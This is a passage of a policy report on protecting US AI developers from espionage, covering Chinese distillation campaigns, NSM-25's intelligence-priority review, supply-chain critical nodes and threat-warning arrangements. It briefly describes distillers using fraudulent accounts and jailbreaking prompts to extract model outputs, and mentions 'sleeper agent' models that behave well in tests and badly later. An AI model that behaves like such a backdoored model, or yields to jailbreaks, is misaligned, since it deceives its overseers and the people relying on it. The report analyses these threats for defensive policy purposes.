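5. They train their own model to write what the original wrote. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Training on a collected answer adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of each token in it, usually by reducing the negative logarithm of that probability. If the student gave the right token a 10 per cent chance, the penalty is about 2.3. At 60 per cent it is about 0.5.

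The student model is trained without access to the original's weights, and it learns only about the things its makers thought to ask. The makers also need a reasonable model to start from. In an April 2026 memo on distillation, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, acknowledged that such copies do not reproduce the original's full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A distiller therefore gets less than a thief who copies the weights, but can repeat the process whenever a better model comes out, without breaking into anything.

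Blocking accounts does not stop every method of obtaining AI technology. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thought that developers might stop direct campaigns fairly easily but would struggle with rivals who buy conversations from third parties. Someone who buys the saved chats of an app's users never contacts the developer.

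### What developers and officials have reported

Much of the early public evidence came from the targeted companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Defense One (2026) reported. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. The same month OpenAI told members of the House China Select Committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, sometimes by new and disguised methods. Google has also made disclosures.

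The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios wrote to the heads of federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier systems. The campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, along with jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Kratsios named no companies.

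Some coverage went further than Kratsios had. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called the culprits "China-backed", whereas the memo, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, described the foreign entities as "principally based in China". A company can be based in China without acting for the state, and Chhabria's ruling four months later depended on that distinction.

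In their September advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent, while "almost certainly", which Biden used for foreign states' aims, means at least 95 per cent. The claim that the Chinese government was aware of the extraction is also much weaker than a claim that it directed or funded it.

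It is less clear how much the campaigns achieved. Just Security wrote in the spring that their scale and persistence suggested distillation was valuable, but that the public record did not show how central it was to any one Chinese developer. The agencies later called it the core of the companies' development strategy and said it made their work much faster and cheaper. The amount of text alone does not show how much distillation helped. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Distilled text could not replace that basic training, but it could be very useful in the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason with much smaller amounts of carefully chosen material.

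Just Security also argued that the extracted abilities could spread from a few companies to the rest of the Chinese industry, through published methods and freely downloadable models, and from there to the military and intelligence services. The spread within the industry is quite likely, since several of the accused companies publish their models. The spread to the military and intelligence services is an inference from China's policy of joining civilian and military research.

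None of these accusations has the standing of the Ding theft verdict, which a jury reached after hearing both sides. Developers have a commercial interest in measures against cheaper competitors, and the administration has its own dispute with Beijing. Still, three competing American companies gave similar accounts, and three agencies then named those accused. Large-scale distillation very probably took place, but the Chinese government's part in it is much less certain.

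### Whether distillation is theft

American officials increasingly describe distillation as theft. On 22 April 2026, the day before the White House memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The argument for calling it theft is that a distiller benefits from someone else's very expensive research, lies about who it is to do so, and uses the result to compete with the victim. The agencies made a narrower complaint, objecting to unauthorised access and breaches of the developers' terms of use while accepting that distillation in general is a legitimate research technique.

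Breaking a developer's terms of service is ordinarily a breach of contract, for which the developer can close the account or sue. Whether it is also theft of a trade secret under federal law depends on how the distiller got the information and whether that information was secret. The statute treats misrepresentation as an improper means, which would seem to cover thousands of accounts opened under false names, but it expressly allows reverse engineering, which distillation closely resembles. Answers that the developer sells to anyone who pays are hard to call secret, but reasoning that it deliberately hides is a better candidate. A company that uses fake accounts to trick a model into revealing hidden reasoning therefore comes close to stealing a trade secret, while one that buys ordinary answers under its own name does not.

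Critics also point out that American developers trained their models on books, articles and websites without the authors' permission, and defended this in court as fair use. This makes the moral complaint look somewhat inconsistent, but the complaint about fake accounts still stands, since reading a public web page requires no false identity.

Chinese replies have mostly addressed the motive for the accusations. A commentary published by Fudan University called the April memo part of a new round of technology controls and attributed it to "deeper U.S. unease over China's AI advances", especially in open-source models. By September Beijing was warning of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. After the sanctions over Ding, the commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI came from long investment in basic research and had "nothing to do with" stealing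 trade secrets. As a general denial, this goes too far, because a jury convicted Ding of theft. But Chinese developers have published original work that others use, so theft and distillation cannot explain all of their progress.

### How well the 2024 list has held up

The table sets the routes in NSM-25, with distillation added, against the public evidence.

| Route | Most valuable thing it could yield | Best public evidence | Standing in December 2026 |
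|---|---|---|---|
| Research collaborations | Unpublished methods | No well-documented case at a frontier developer | Inferred from other fields |
| Investment schemes | Code and technical plans | MiraclePlus's stake in Ding's company | State Department finding |
| Insiders | Anything the job gives access to | Ding's 2,000 pages | Theft proved; benefit to China's government not proved |
| Cyber espionage | Weights | Nvidia, 2022 | Thieves were criminals; no confirmed state theft of weights |
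| Gray-zone methods | Weights held on local servers | No well-documented case at a frontier developer | Inferred |
| Distillation (not in NSM-25) | An approximate copy of some abilities | Developers' reports and the September 2026 advisory | Alleged by companies and agencies |

Biden was right to include insiders, and including investors was reasonable even though the known case took an unexpected form. Thin evidence of state hacking is a poor reason to drop it from the list, because a successful operation would be the least visible to the public. The serious omission is distillation. It is partly excusable because the agencies date the distillation campaigns to "at least late 2024", about when Biden signed the memorandum, and he offered his methods as examples rather than a complete list. Trump's NSPM-11 ordered agencies to protect models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump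 orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

The list matches later cases less well on who takes the technology. Section 3.2 describes foreign states and their intelligence services, but courts and agencies have since named an engineer with a start-up, an investment firm and six commercial AI developers. Some of them may have had official encouragement. Counterintelligence officers look for agents who answer to a foreign service, so they could miss an ambitious employee acting alone or a customer with a few thousand accounts. Feith's 2026 list of China's methods included suppliers and customers as well as hackers, investors, research partners and insiders. Guarding the weights more closely would do little to stop a customer from distilling a model, because distillation requires only the answers that the developer sells.

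## How espionage against AI developers was to become an intelligence priority

American intelligence agencies must divide limited time among the theft of AI technology, missile tests, terrorist groups, foreign wars and other concerns. The ranking of these subjects largely determines which thefts officials in Washington learn about. In section 3.2(b)(i) of NSM-25, Biden ordered officials to review that ranking with AI in mind.

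### How the ranking works

The President's Intelligence Priorities is the top-level list of US intelligence priorities. *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (Biden, 2022), known as NSM-12, describes it as the president's primary means of telling the Intelligence Community which subjects matter most. NSM-12 required the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council (NSC), which brings together the second-ranking officials of the main departments, to meet at least every two years to update the list. If the deputies disagreed, the question went to their bosses, and if the bosses also disagreed, the president decided.

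ODNI turns the president's list into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which agencies work from. When George W. Bush created the framework in 2003, an NSA official described it in a staff newsletter as a matrix that links intelligence issues to particular places or organisations (*NIPF–What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities?*, published by The Intercept in 2018). For example, a row for the theft of AI technology might have columns for China, Russia and Iran, with China ranked Priority 1 and Iran much lower.

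In January 2021, John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, laid down the procedure for setting intelligence priorities in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists' list of published directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, has no later version. The procedure would apply if, for example, the Commerce Department wanted to know whether China's Ministry of State Security was recruiting employees of AI developers.

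1. The Commerce Secretary submits this as something the department needs intelligence on. The heads of intelligence agencies can propose priorities too.
2. A senior specialist, called an Intelligence Topic Expert, weighs it against other requests on the same topic and recommends a priority to the Director.
3. The Director approves the ranking. Only the Director can change a priority, but the president or the national security adviser can order a change, and those two decide the top tier.
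4. Agencies attach the priority's code to their collection requirements and plans for analysis. The NSA might spend more time on the ministry's communications while the CIA looks for sources inside it.
5. Agency heads take the priorities into account when they plan budgets and staffing.
6. Agencies file their reports in a central library. ODNI uses the library to check how much they have produced on each priority, and the Director reports to the president once a year.

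NSM-12 also had a quicker process for emergencies. After consulting the national security adviser, the Director could raise any item to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time.

FAS's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* called the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing American intelligence, but the framework controls money and staff more loosely than that suggests. Under both NSM-12 and Ratcliffe's directive, the priorities "inform" budgets and staffing, so a high rank gives an agency head a good reason to move analysts but does not require moving any particular number. If a subject moves up the ranking without a budget increase, any added analysts have to come from other subjects.

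### What section 3.2(b)(i) ordered

Biden gave the NSC staff and ODNI until 22 January 2025, two days after he left office, to review the president's list and the framework. They were to make recommendations so that the priorities would "improve identification and assessment" of foreign intelligence threats to the American AI ecosystem and closely related sectors, such as semiconductor design and production.

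In the order, Biden did not give the subject a rank or specify who would receive the recommendations or how soon anyone had to act on them. A change to the framework needed only the Director's approval, but a change to the president's list would normally have gone through the deputies and then to the president.

This part of the memorandum also called only for "identification and assessment" of threats, and did not assign the job of stopping them. An agency identifies a threat when it learns, for example, that a foreign service has approached an engineer at an AI developer, and assesses it when it works out what the service wants and how likely it is to succeed.

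The timing was a little unusual because, counting from NSM-12, the deputies should have held a regular update by July 2024, three months before Biden signed NSM-25. Either they had not done enough about AI in that update, or officials wanted a closer look at AI than the regular cycle allowed. ODNI has not published the president's list of intelligence priorities, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

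Only the president and senior officials could check whether the agencies did the work. Under section 6, ODNI had to report to the president by 21 July 2025 on what the Intelligence Community had done under the memorandum and its classified annex. The CIA, the NSA and two other agencies had to attach their own reports. The FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, did not, although ODNI could cover its work in the main report. A second round was due in July 2026, but Trump rescinded the memorandum 46 days before the deadline. Neither administration has published the recommendations or the 2025 report. The reports were meant for the president, so the lack of publication is not evidence that officials skipped them.

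### The fact sheet and the text

The White House described the memorandum more boldly than this on the day of its release.

| Where | Subject | What the memorandum does |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3.2(b)(i) | Identifying and assessing foreign intelligence threats to AI and related sectors | Orders a review and recommendations |
| White House fact sheet | Collection on competitors' operations against the AI sector | "Makes" it a top-tier intelligence priority |
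| Sullivan's speech | "Addressing adversary threats" against the AI sector | "Establishes" it as a top-tier priority, with more resources and personnel |

Sullivan's version was the broadest, because "addressing" a threat includes stopping it. He was also the only one of the three to promise more staff.

The decision missing from the public text may be in the classified annex. Governments keep such rankings secret, and Ratcliffe's directive treats the exposure of priorities as a risk to weigh when setting them. Axios reported that the annex mainly covers adversary threats, which could include spying on AI developers, though Biden's own description named only adversaries' use of AI. If the annex had already settled the rank, it is unclear why a review was still needed. Perhaps the annex set the general rank and left details, such as which countries and which agencies, to the review. But the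 review covered the president's own list as well as the framework, which would be odd if Biden had just changed that list.

Biden or Sullivan could also have raised the priority separately. As national security adviser, Sullivan could order the Director to change a priority, which would have made his own statement true. The deputies may also have moved AI up in the regular 2024 update. In either case, the fact sheet would have credited the memorandum with a decision made elsewhere.

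A simpler possibility is that officials announced the result they expected. Sullivan's own staff were to carry out the review with ODNI, so he could be fairly sure what they would recommend. This is probably the best explanation, because it accounts for both the confident announcement and the need for a review without assuming a secret decision. The public evidence does not rule out the other explanations, but it does show that the White House wanted espionage against AI developers in the top tier and that the published text did not put it there.

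### Signs of a result since January 2025

The Intelligence Community's most regular public statement is the annual threat assessment that Congress requires. ODNI published the 2025 edition, *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), two months after the review was due. The agencies wrote that Beijing wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to The Edge Malaysia's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* (2025). The law firm Steptoe noted that the report listed transnational criminals first among the threats, and took this as a sign of how the government would rank its intelligence collection. If Steptoe was right, efforts to protect AI developers were competing with efforts against drug cartels for attention under the new administration.

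In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the next assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee alongside the directors of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). ODNI called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies were clearly giving AI more attention. But a threat assessment describes dangers and does not set out the framework's priorities, so agencies can write a good deal about Chinese AI while assigning few people to find Chinese spies in San Francisco.

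Intelligence authorisation acts are not much help either, because Congress puts the detailed amounts for each programme in a classified schedule and the government publishes only overall totals. A large increase for AI counterintelligence would be invisible from outside. Congress can require more openness, though. FAS noted that the act for 2021 required the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, to publish unclassified analyses about China. Lawmakers could ask for a similar public account of spying on AI developers.

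The agencies' own announcements are the best evidence that intelligence is being collected on the subject. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted." The advisory is consistent with the subject having a higher priority after NSM-25, but developers had reported the campaigns months earlier, and the agencies may have relied heavily on their accounts.

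*New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reports that in November the FBI launched Countershift, a programme against AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The programme does not deal with theft from AI developers.

### Fewer people to do the work

The public evidence about staff suggests the opposite of what Sullivan promised. ODNI's main unit for this work, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, coordinates counterintelligence across the government. Its tasks include piecing together information on emerging campaigns, such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers in important industries. Section 3.2(b)(i) was meant to improve very similar work.

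By September 2025 a reorganisation had cut the center's leadership from six senior directors and assistant directors to one acting director, a former senior official said in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). Other former officials expected more cuts and said that only Congress could close the center, but the administration could reduce it to a shell. ODNI also decided to end its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined what agencies knew about hacking campaigns.

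Most of these sources were former officials who spoke anonymously, and some may have been defending their old offices. They agreed with current officials that some reform could help by removing bureaucratic barriers to sharing intelligence. Still, the loss of five leaders out of six is a fairly specific claim, and ODNI did not respond to Defense One's request for comment.

The FBI matters even more for AI developers because the law sharply limits what the CIA and the NSA may do to people inside the United States. An engineer in California who is copying files for a foreign service is therefore mainly the FBI's responsibility. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, attributed the cuts to Trump and FBI Director Kash Patel's focus on violent crime and immigration. Marcus, in *Patel needs to wake up*, reported that the administration had moved thousands of agents to immigration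 cases, and that former senior agents thought this left the country open to espionage.

One former official told Defense One that an acquaintance had tried to contact the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and was told that "the entire office is out patrolling the streets of Washington, D.C." This is a second-hand account of one incident, so it is weak evidence about the whole bureau. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a more balanced picture, citing current and former officials who said that the FBI and the Justice Department still had skilled leaders in many important national security posts, but significantly fewer experts behind them than a year earlier.

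No agency has published the number of people who work to counter espionage against AI developers. That number could have grown while total staff shrank, if managers protected the AI work and made the cuts elsewhere. It probably didn't grow much, because investigating Chinese recruitment at AI developers takes the same skills, languages and contacts as investigating it at aircraft manufacturers, and the cuts fell on the people who have them.

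The FBI has been through a similar shift before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its director, Robert Mueller, moved resources to terrorism just as Chinese espionage was growing fast, according to The Bulwark. Its history of the bureau describes spy hunters who had to relearn their craft. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". Rebuilding an experienced counterintelligence squad takes years, even though a president can change a priority's rank in the framework in a day.

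*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026. The official who approves the intelligence priorities now also hears regularly from people who care about AI developers. That could help move espionage against those developers up the list of priorities, although Patel and the Justice Department still decide the FBI's staffing.

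### Finding a spy and securing a model

A high intelligence priority can help agencies detect and stop espionage if enough people work on it. The NSA may intercept a message in which a Chinese officer asks for the names of engineers who handle model weights. The CIA may recruit someone who knows which developers the Ministry of State Security has already infiltrated. Analysts can then notice that the same false recruiter has contacted employees at three companies, a pattern no single company could see. According to The Bulwark, a group of FBI counterintelligence veterans under David Szady went further in the early 2000s and began blocking or trapping foreign agents pre-emptively instead of only hunting for spies already in place.

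All of this depends on agencies passing the information on. Intelligence Community Directive 191, the "duty to warn" directive, requires agencies to warn people who face killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but it does not cover theft. An agency that learns of a plan to steal a model may therefore decide that protecting its source matters more than warning the developer. Trump's NSPM-11, which has its own order on intelligence collection, also told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). Such relationships would make a warning more likely to reach the right person in time.

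Early detection matters more for model weights than for most secrets. If the FBI discovers an informant inside a developer after a year, it can still arrest him and prevent further leaks. But it cannot recover stolen weights, even if it discovers the theft within a week, and the thief can copy them freely.

Even if a higher intelligence priority leads to timely warnings, only the developers can reduce the number of employees able to copy model weights or limit how much data can leave their servers in a day. Under Ratcliffe's directive, the allied governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand receive a version of the American intelligence priorities, so they may know more than the developers do about where AI espionage ranks.

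## How agencies were to find weak points and help companies

In section 3.2(b)(ii) of NSM-25, Biden ordered officials to look for weak points in the suppliers and infrastructure that AI developers rely on. Developers depend on chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, open-source software and the electricity grid, and a foreign spy who wants a model may find one of these easier to enter than the developer's own offices. Biden's staff also promised that the government would warn developers about the spies.

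### The critical-node task

Biden gave ODNI 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain" and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. ODNI had to work with the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and other intelligence agencies. From then on, all of them were to take all appropriate and lawful steps to reduce the risks.

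The memorandum defines neither "critical node" nor "supply chain". In March 2026 the NSA published guidance that counted training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services as parts of the AI supply chain, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. On that reading, a node could be a chip factory, a cloud company or a free software library that every developer uses. A node is presumably "critical" if losing it would do great damage and it would be hard to replace.

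Disrupting a node is different from compromising it, because a saboteur wants a data centre to stop working, while a spy wants it to keep running so he can copy what passes through. The mention of disruption is the only part of section 3.2 that clearly covers sabotage. IAPS considered sabotage a real risk because researchers have made "sleeper agent" models that behave well in tests and badly later. China could use the same techniques on models meant for American infrastructure or the military.

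The deadline fell three months into Trump's term, which left the work to the new administration's discretion. AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, made the same point about the memorandum as a whole. ODNI has not published a list of nodes and is unlikely to, because it would be very useful to spies. A more serious weakness is that the public text did not order the agencies to tell companies that they were on the list.

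### One data centre, worked through

Suppose an AI developer keeps a copy of its newest model's weights on servers rented from a data centre operator in Virginia. The operator has 150 employees and dozens of contractors, and it has never sold anything to the Pentagon.

ODNI would first decide whether the site is a critical node. It probably is, because it holds the weights of a leading model, and perhaps also because the developer would need weeks to move its customers' traffic elsewhere. A site that held only an old model and had spare capacity nearby probably would not qualify.

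The agencies would then list the plausible ways in and look for something to do about each.

| Way in | Possible result | What an agency could do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign service recruits a technician | Theft of weights | The FBI warns the operator and investigates | The operator, unless the FBI can make an arrest |
| Hackers take over a contractor's account | Theft of weights | CISA or the NSA describes the hackers' methods | The operator |
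| A supplier keeps remote control of power equipment | Shutdown | Regulators bar certain foreign equipment | The government |
| A foreign investor buys part of the operator | Access to plans, staff and premises | CFIUS reviews the deal | The president, who can block it |

The government has power over equipment and investment. Feith recalled in his testimony that in 2024 Biden ordered the sale of a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, after CFIUS found that its foreign equipment could help spies. Officials have much less power over technicians and stolen accounts, which are the most likely routes to the weights. The operator could encrypt the weights on its drives, but ordinary servers decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder with enough control of the machine could still read them.

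Feith's evidence on power equipment concerns disruption. In 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Deye remotely disabled some of its inverters (devices that convert electric current) abroad during a commercial dispute. On 22 July 2026 a routine fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup generators, and voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago. There was no blackout, but a saboteur who controlled enough equipment could try to cause the same swings deliberately.

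Searching for critical nodes works better for protecting model weights than for protecting know-how. RAND observed that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. It noted that these insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Officials cannot list everyone who holds such knowledge, such as why a training run failed.

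### The promise of timely information

The White House said in its fact sheet that the memorandum directed agencies to give AI developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information". Sullivan repeated the promise in his speech and compared it to the government's earlier work to protect other private industries.

The memorandum's public text contains no order to warn individual developers. Section 3.2(a) makes it policy to provide "appropriate Government assistance" to organisations outside government "as necessary", without naming an agency or a date. Section 3.3(h)(ii) requires the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance, "where appropriate", on known AI cybersecurity vulnerabilities and threats and how to deal with them. The R Street Institute, a think tank, highlighted this guidance in its summary of the memorandum's cybersecurity measures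 and did not mention any order to warn individual developers.

Published guidance cannot replace a private warning, because it cannot name a suspected contractor and China's Ministry of State Security can read it too. The best basis for the promised warnings is probably the critical-node task, which orders agencies to take all appropriate steps to reduce a risk. Those steps could include a private call to the company concerned. But this would protect only companies on the critical-node list, and Biden set no deadline for the call.

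### What the agencies have given developers

The FBI can approach a company about a particular employee, and CISA advises private companies on cybersecurity. The AI Security Center, the NSA's unit for protecting AI systems, can use what the agency learns from foreign communications.

Most of what the agencies have published since October 2024 is general advice. In May 2025, the AI Security Center and its partners explained how to secure the data used to train and run AI systems (HSToday, *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*). In March 2026, NSA and its allies published a paper on supply chains that advised organisations to quarantine and test outside data and check its origin with digital signatures (TechInformed, *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*). The following month, NSA announced joint guidance with Australia's cyber security agency and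 others on adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (NSA, 2026).

This advice is useful, but much of it covers the risks of what an organisation brings in from outside. The supply chain paper warns of malware hidden in model weights, which matters to a company that downloads someone else's model. A developer worried about spies is concerned that its own weights may be stolen. The NSA had also given similar advice before NSM-25, when it joined CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in issuing guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023.

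The September 2026 advisory on distillation came closest to what the White House had promised. It described how the Chinese companies obtained accounts, so developers could search their own records for the same patterns, but it appeared seven months after Anthropic and OpenAI complained. The agencies may have told developers more in private, but they rarely announce such briefings.

The AI Security Center has a narrower mission than Sullivan's promise implied. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, a page that uses the unit's new name, it promotes secure AI in national security systems and among the companies that supply the military. It also works with industry and universities to defend the nation's AI more broadly. A developer that sells to the Pentagon fits this mission easily, but the data centre operator in the example might not.

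The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also set up a system for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information on threats, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. Members can compare suspicious accounts without a security clearance, but they cannot see a foreign service's internal messages, and the system does not help start-ups outside the group.

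IAPS wanted a more organised system, with both classified and unclassified warnings and regularly updated voluntary guidelines on protecting unreleased models. It also proposed making AI and advanced computing an official critical infrastructure sector, with one lead agency that developers could contact. The Energy Department already does something similar for electricity companies, through a programme for sharing information on cyber risks.

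### Why a warning is hard to pass on

Suppose the NSA intercepts a call in which a foreign officer boasts of having a contractor inside a data centre in Virginia. The full report is classified, and probably nobody at the operator has the clearance to read it. Even if the head of security does, the engineer who manages the contractors' accounts may not. The head of security would then have to ask the engineer for an urgent search without explaining why.

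The NSA could write a version that leaves out the source. Intelligence officers call this a tear line, because they once separated the shareable part of a report by tearing the page. In this version, the NSA might advise the operator to review contractors' access. That protects the source, but with dozens of contractors the operator might search for weeks or give up. If the NSA names the contractor, the foreign service could infer from his sudden dismissal that someone is listening to its calls.

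Section 701 of S. 4615, an intelligence bill before the U.S. Congress, would address some of these problems by having the AI Security Center run a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence on threats such as theft, sabotage and distillation. The Center would have to write procedures for lowering the classification of what it shares, for example by using tear lines. When choosing participants, it could consider how many staff with security clearances a company has. Companies could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity and could not pass it to outsiders without permission.

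The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the pilot as one for frontier AI developers, but the bill's definition covers only those that supply an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A developer with an excellent model but no such contract would be left out, although its weights would be just as valuable to a thief. The bill would also set up a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department and have the AI Security Center offer a test-bed to outside AI security researchers.

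A company can also ignore a warning. Section 3.2 gave no agency the power to make a company act, and the Senate pilot could not set standards or requirements. A company might decide that a vague warning does not justify locking out contractors during a busy month. Developers have strong reasons to protect expensive models, but a developer whose weights are stolen can still sell access to the model, while others bear much of the harm to the national lead. The developer's own interest may therefore justify less security than the country would want.

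### The hearing of 21 July 2026

The House Intelligence Committee had been criticizing US counterintelligence for some time. Its *Chairman Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing to Examine U.S. Counterintelligence Posture* (2025) said that the United States had failed to adopt a strategic approach. On 21 July 2026 the committee held a hearing on threats since the attacks of 11 September 2001, at which former officials made much the same criticism about AI.

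Witnesses told the committee that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology and should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, Defense One reported. Cilluffo wanted to rethink counterintelligence because the government is no longer the only one with important secrets. McMaster blamed the agencies' lag on the shift to counterterrorism after 2001. Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser for AI, said that targets now especially included private companies and that AI would itself help detect human spies. Seth Jones of CSIS said that many individual states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

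The article gives no figures for staff, warnings or thefts, so its account of the gap relies on the judgement of experienced people. It usefully compares AI with quantum computing, where recent executive orders gave the FBI and the Intelligence Community specific work in protecting research from foreign spies. The White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but it had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework.

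### Feith's threshold and compact

Feith's proposals come from a later hearing. His written testimony mentions the power fault of 22 July, the day after the July session. The House Intelligence Committee listed him, Cilluffo and Jones as witnesses at a hearing on whether the country's security institutions suited the threats from China and Russia. Legis1, a legislative news service, dated the hearing 2 September 2026.

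Feith argued that the government often learns too late which companies matter. A start-up can go from obscure to strategically important in six months, when a prototype works or the military comes to rely on its product. He called this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold". He said Washington has no systematic way of noticing it and often finds out only because the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence is looking for such companies.

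He proposed that the Intelligence Community, with the FBI and several departments, lead a formal effort to identify these companies. A company that crossed the threshold would be offered a named counterintelligence contact, better threat intelligence, a voluntary security assessment and advice on insiders and foreign investors. It would face stricter obligations only if it received classified information, a sensitive contract or other government access.

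He wanted a "durable government-industry security compact" for frontier AI developers. The government would provide classified intelligence, help with investigations and staff vetting, and fast coordination after an incident. Developers would have to meet "serious standards" for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response. The compact would improve on NSM-25 by asking for something in return for help, and would give an FBI officer better grounds for telling a developer its controls were too weak.

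Neither proposal is complete. Feith did not say what measurement would show that a company had crossed the threshold, and a loose test could put more companies on the list than the FBI could serve. He also did not explain what would happen if a developer accepted the intelligence but missed the standards. The government could stop sharing intelligence, but that would leave a poorly protected model even less protected. RAND has described a similar arrangement, in which developers regulate themselves while the government helps with standards, intelligence and technical expertise. It also described three arrangements with stronger checks on compliance.

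### Objections to closer ties

Closer ties between developers and agencies could give the government access to more personal data. A developer looking for distillers has to examine accounts, payments and sometimes conversations, most of them belonging to ordinary customers. If it passes the results to the NSA or the FBI, people who asked a chatbot about their health or politics could end up in an intelligence file. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, supported stronger partnerships with companies but said the United States "must not—and need not—replicate" the surveillance systems of authoritarian states, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

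The Senate pilot has some protection against this, since it would not authorise new collection of intelligence on Americans and the NSA would have to consult ODNI's civil liberties officer. But the bill would also exempt whatever companies hand over from public records laws, which protects trade secrets and makes misuse harder for outsiders to discover. A sensible rule would be to share technical details, such as the addresses and payment patterns of fraudulent accounts, and withhold conversations unless a court orders otherwise.

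The most serious objection is that vetting could drive away foreign-born staff. American AI depends on them, and NSM-25 itself called their lawful entry a national security priority. Feith proposed such vetting, and Trump's NSPM-11 allowed it as help for willing companies. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in February 2022. The official who ended it said that it had created a harmful perception of bias against people with ties to China, though he had found no evidence that prejudice drove its cases. The dispute has continued. One of the three witnesses at a June 2026 hearing on Chinese economic espionage was the president of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, according to Small Wars Journal's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026).

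Screening by origin also works badly. Suppose a developer has 2,000 foreign-born employees, two of whom work for a foreign intelligence service. A test that caught both but wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others would accuse about 40 innocent people, and would miss any American who was selling secrets. Feith recommended looking at conduct, privileged access, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity while protecting civil liberties. The Ding case supports this approach, because an alert on large uploads to a personal account could have singled out Ding within the first year, while a rule about nationality would have put thousands of Google employees under suspicion.

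Companies that depend on the government's help also face a risk, because agencies can withdraw it. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) lists this as a key point for clients. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, but they do not have to.

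Under the Senate bill, a developer that lost its government contracts would also lose its place in the pilot. The bill bars the NSA from excluding a company for its political views, but this would not help a company that no longer qualified. A dispute over how the military may use a model could therefore cut a developer off from warnings about spies, even though theft of the model would harm the country just as much.

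## What the memorandum required of AI companies

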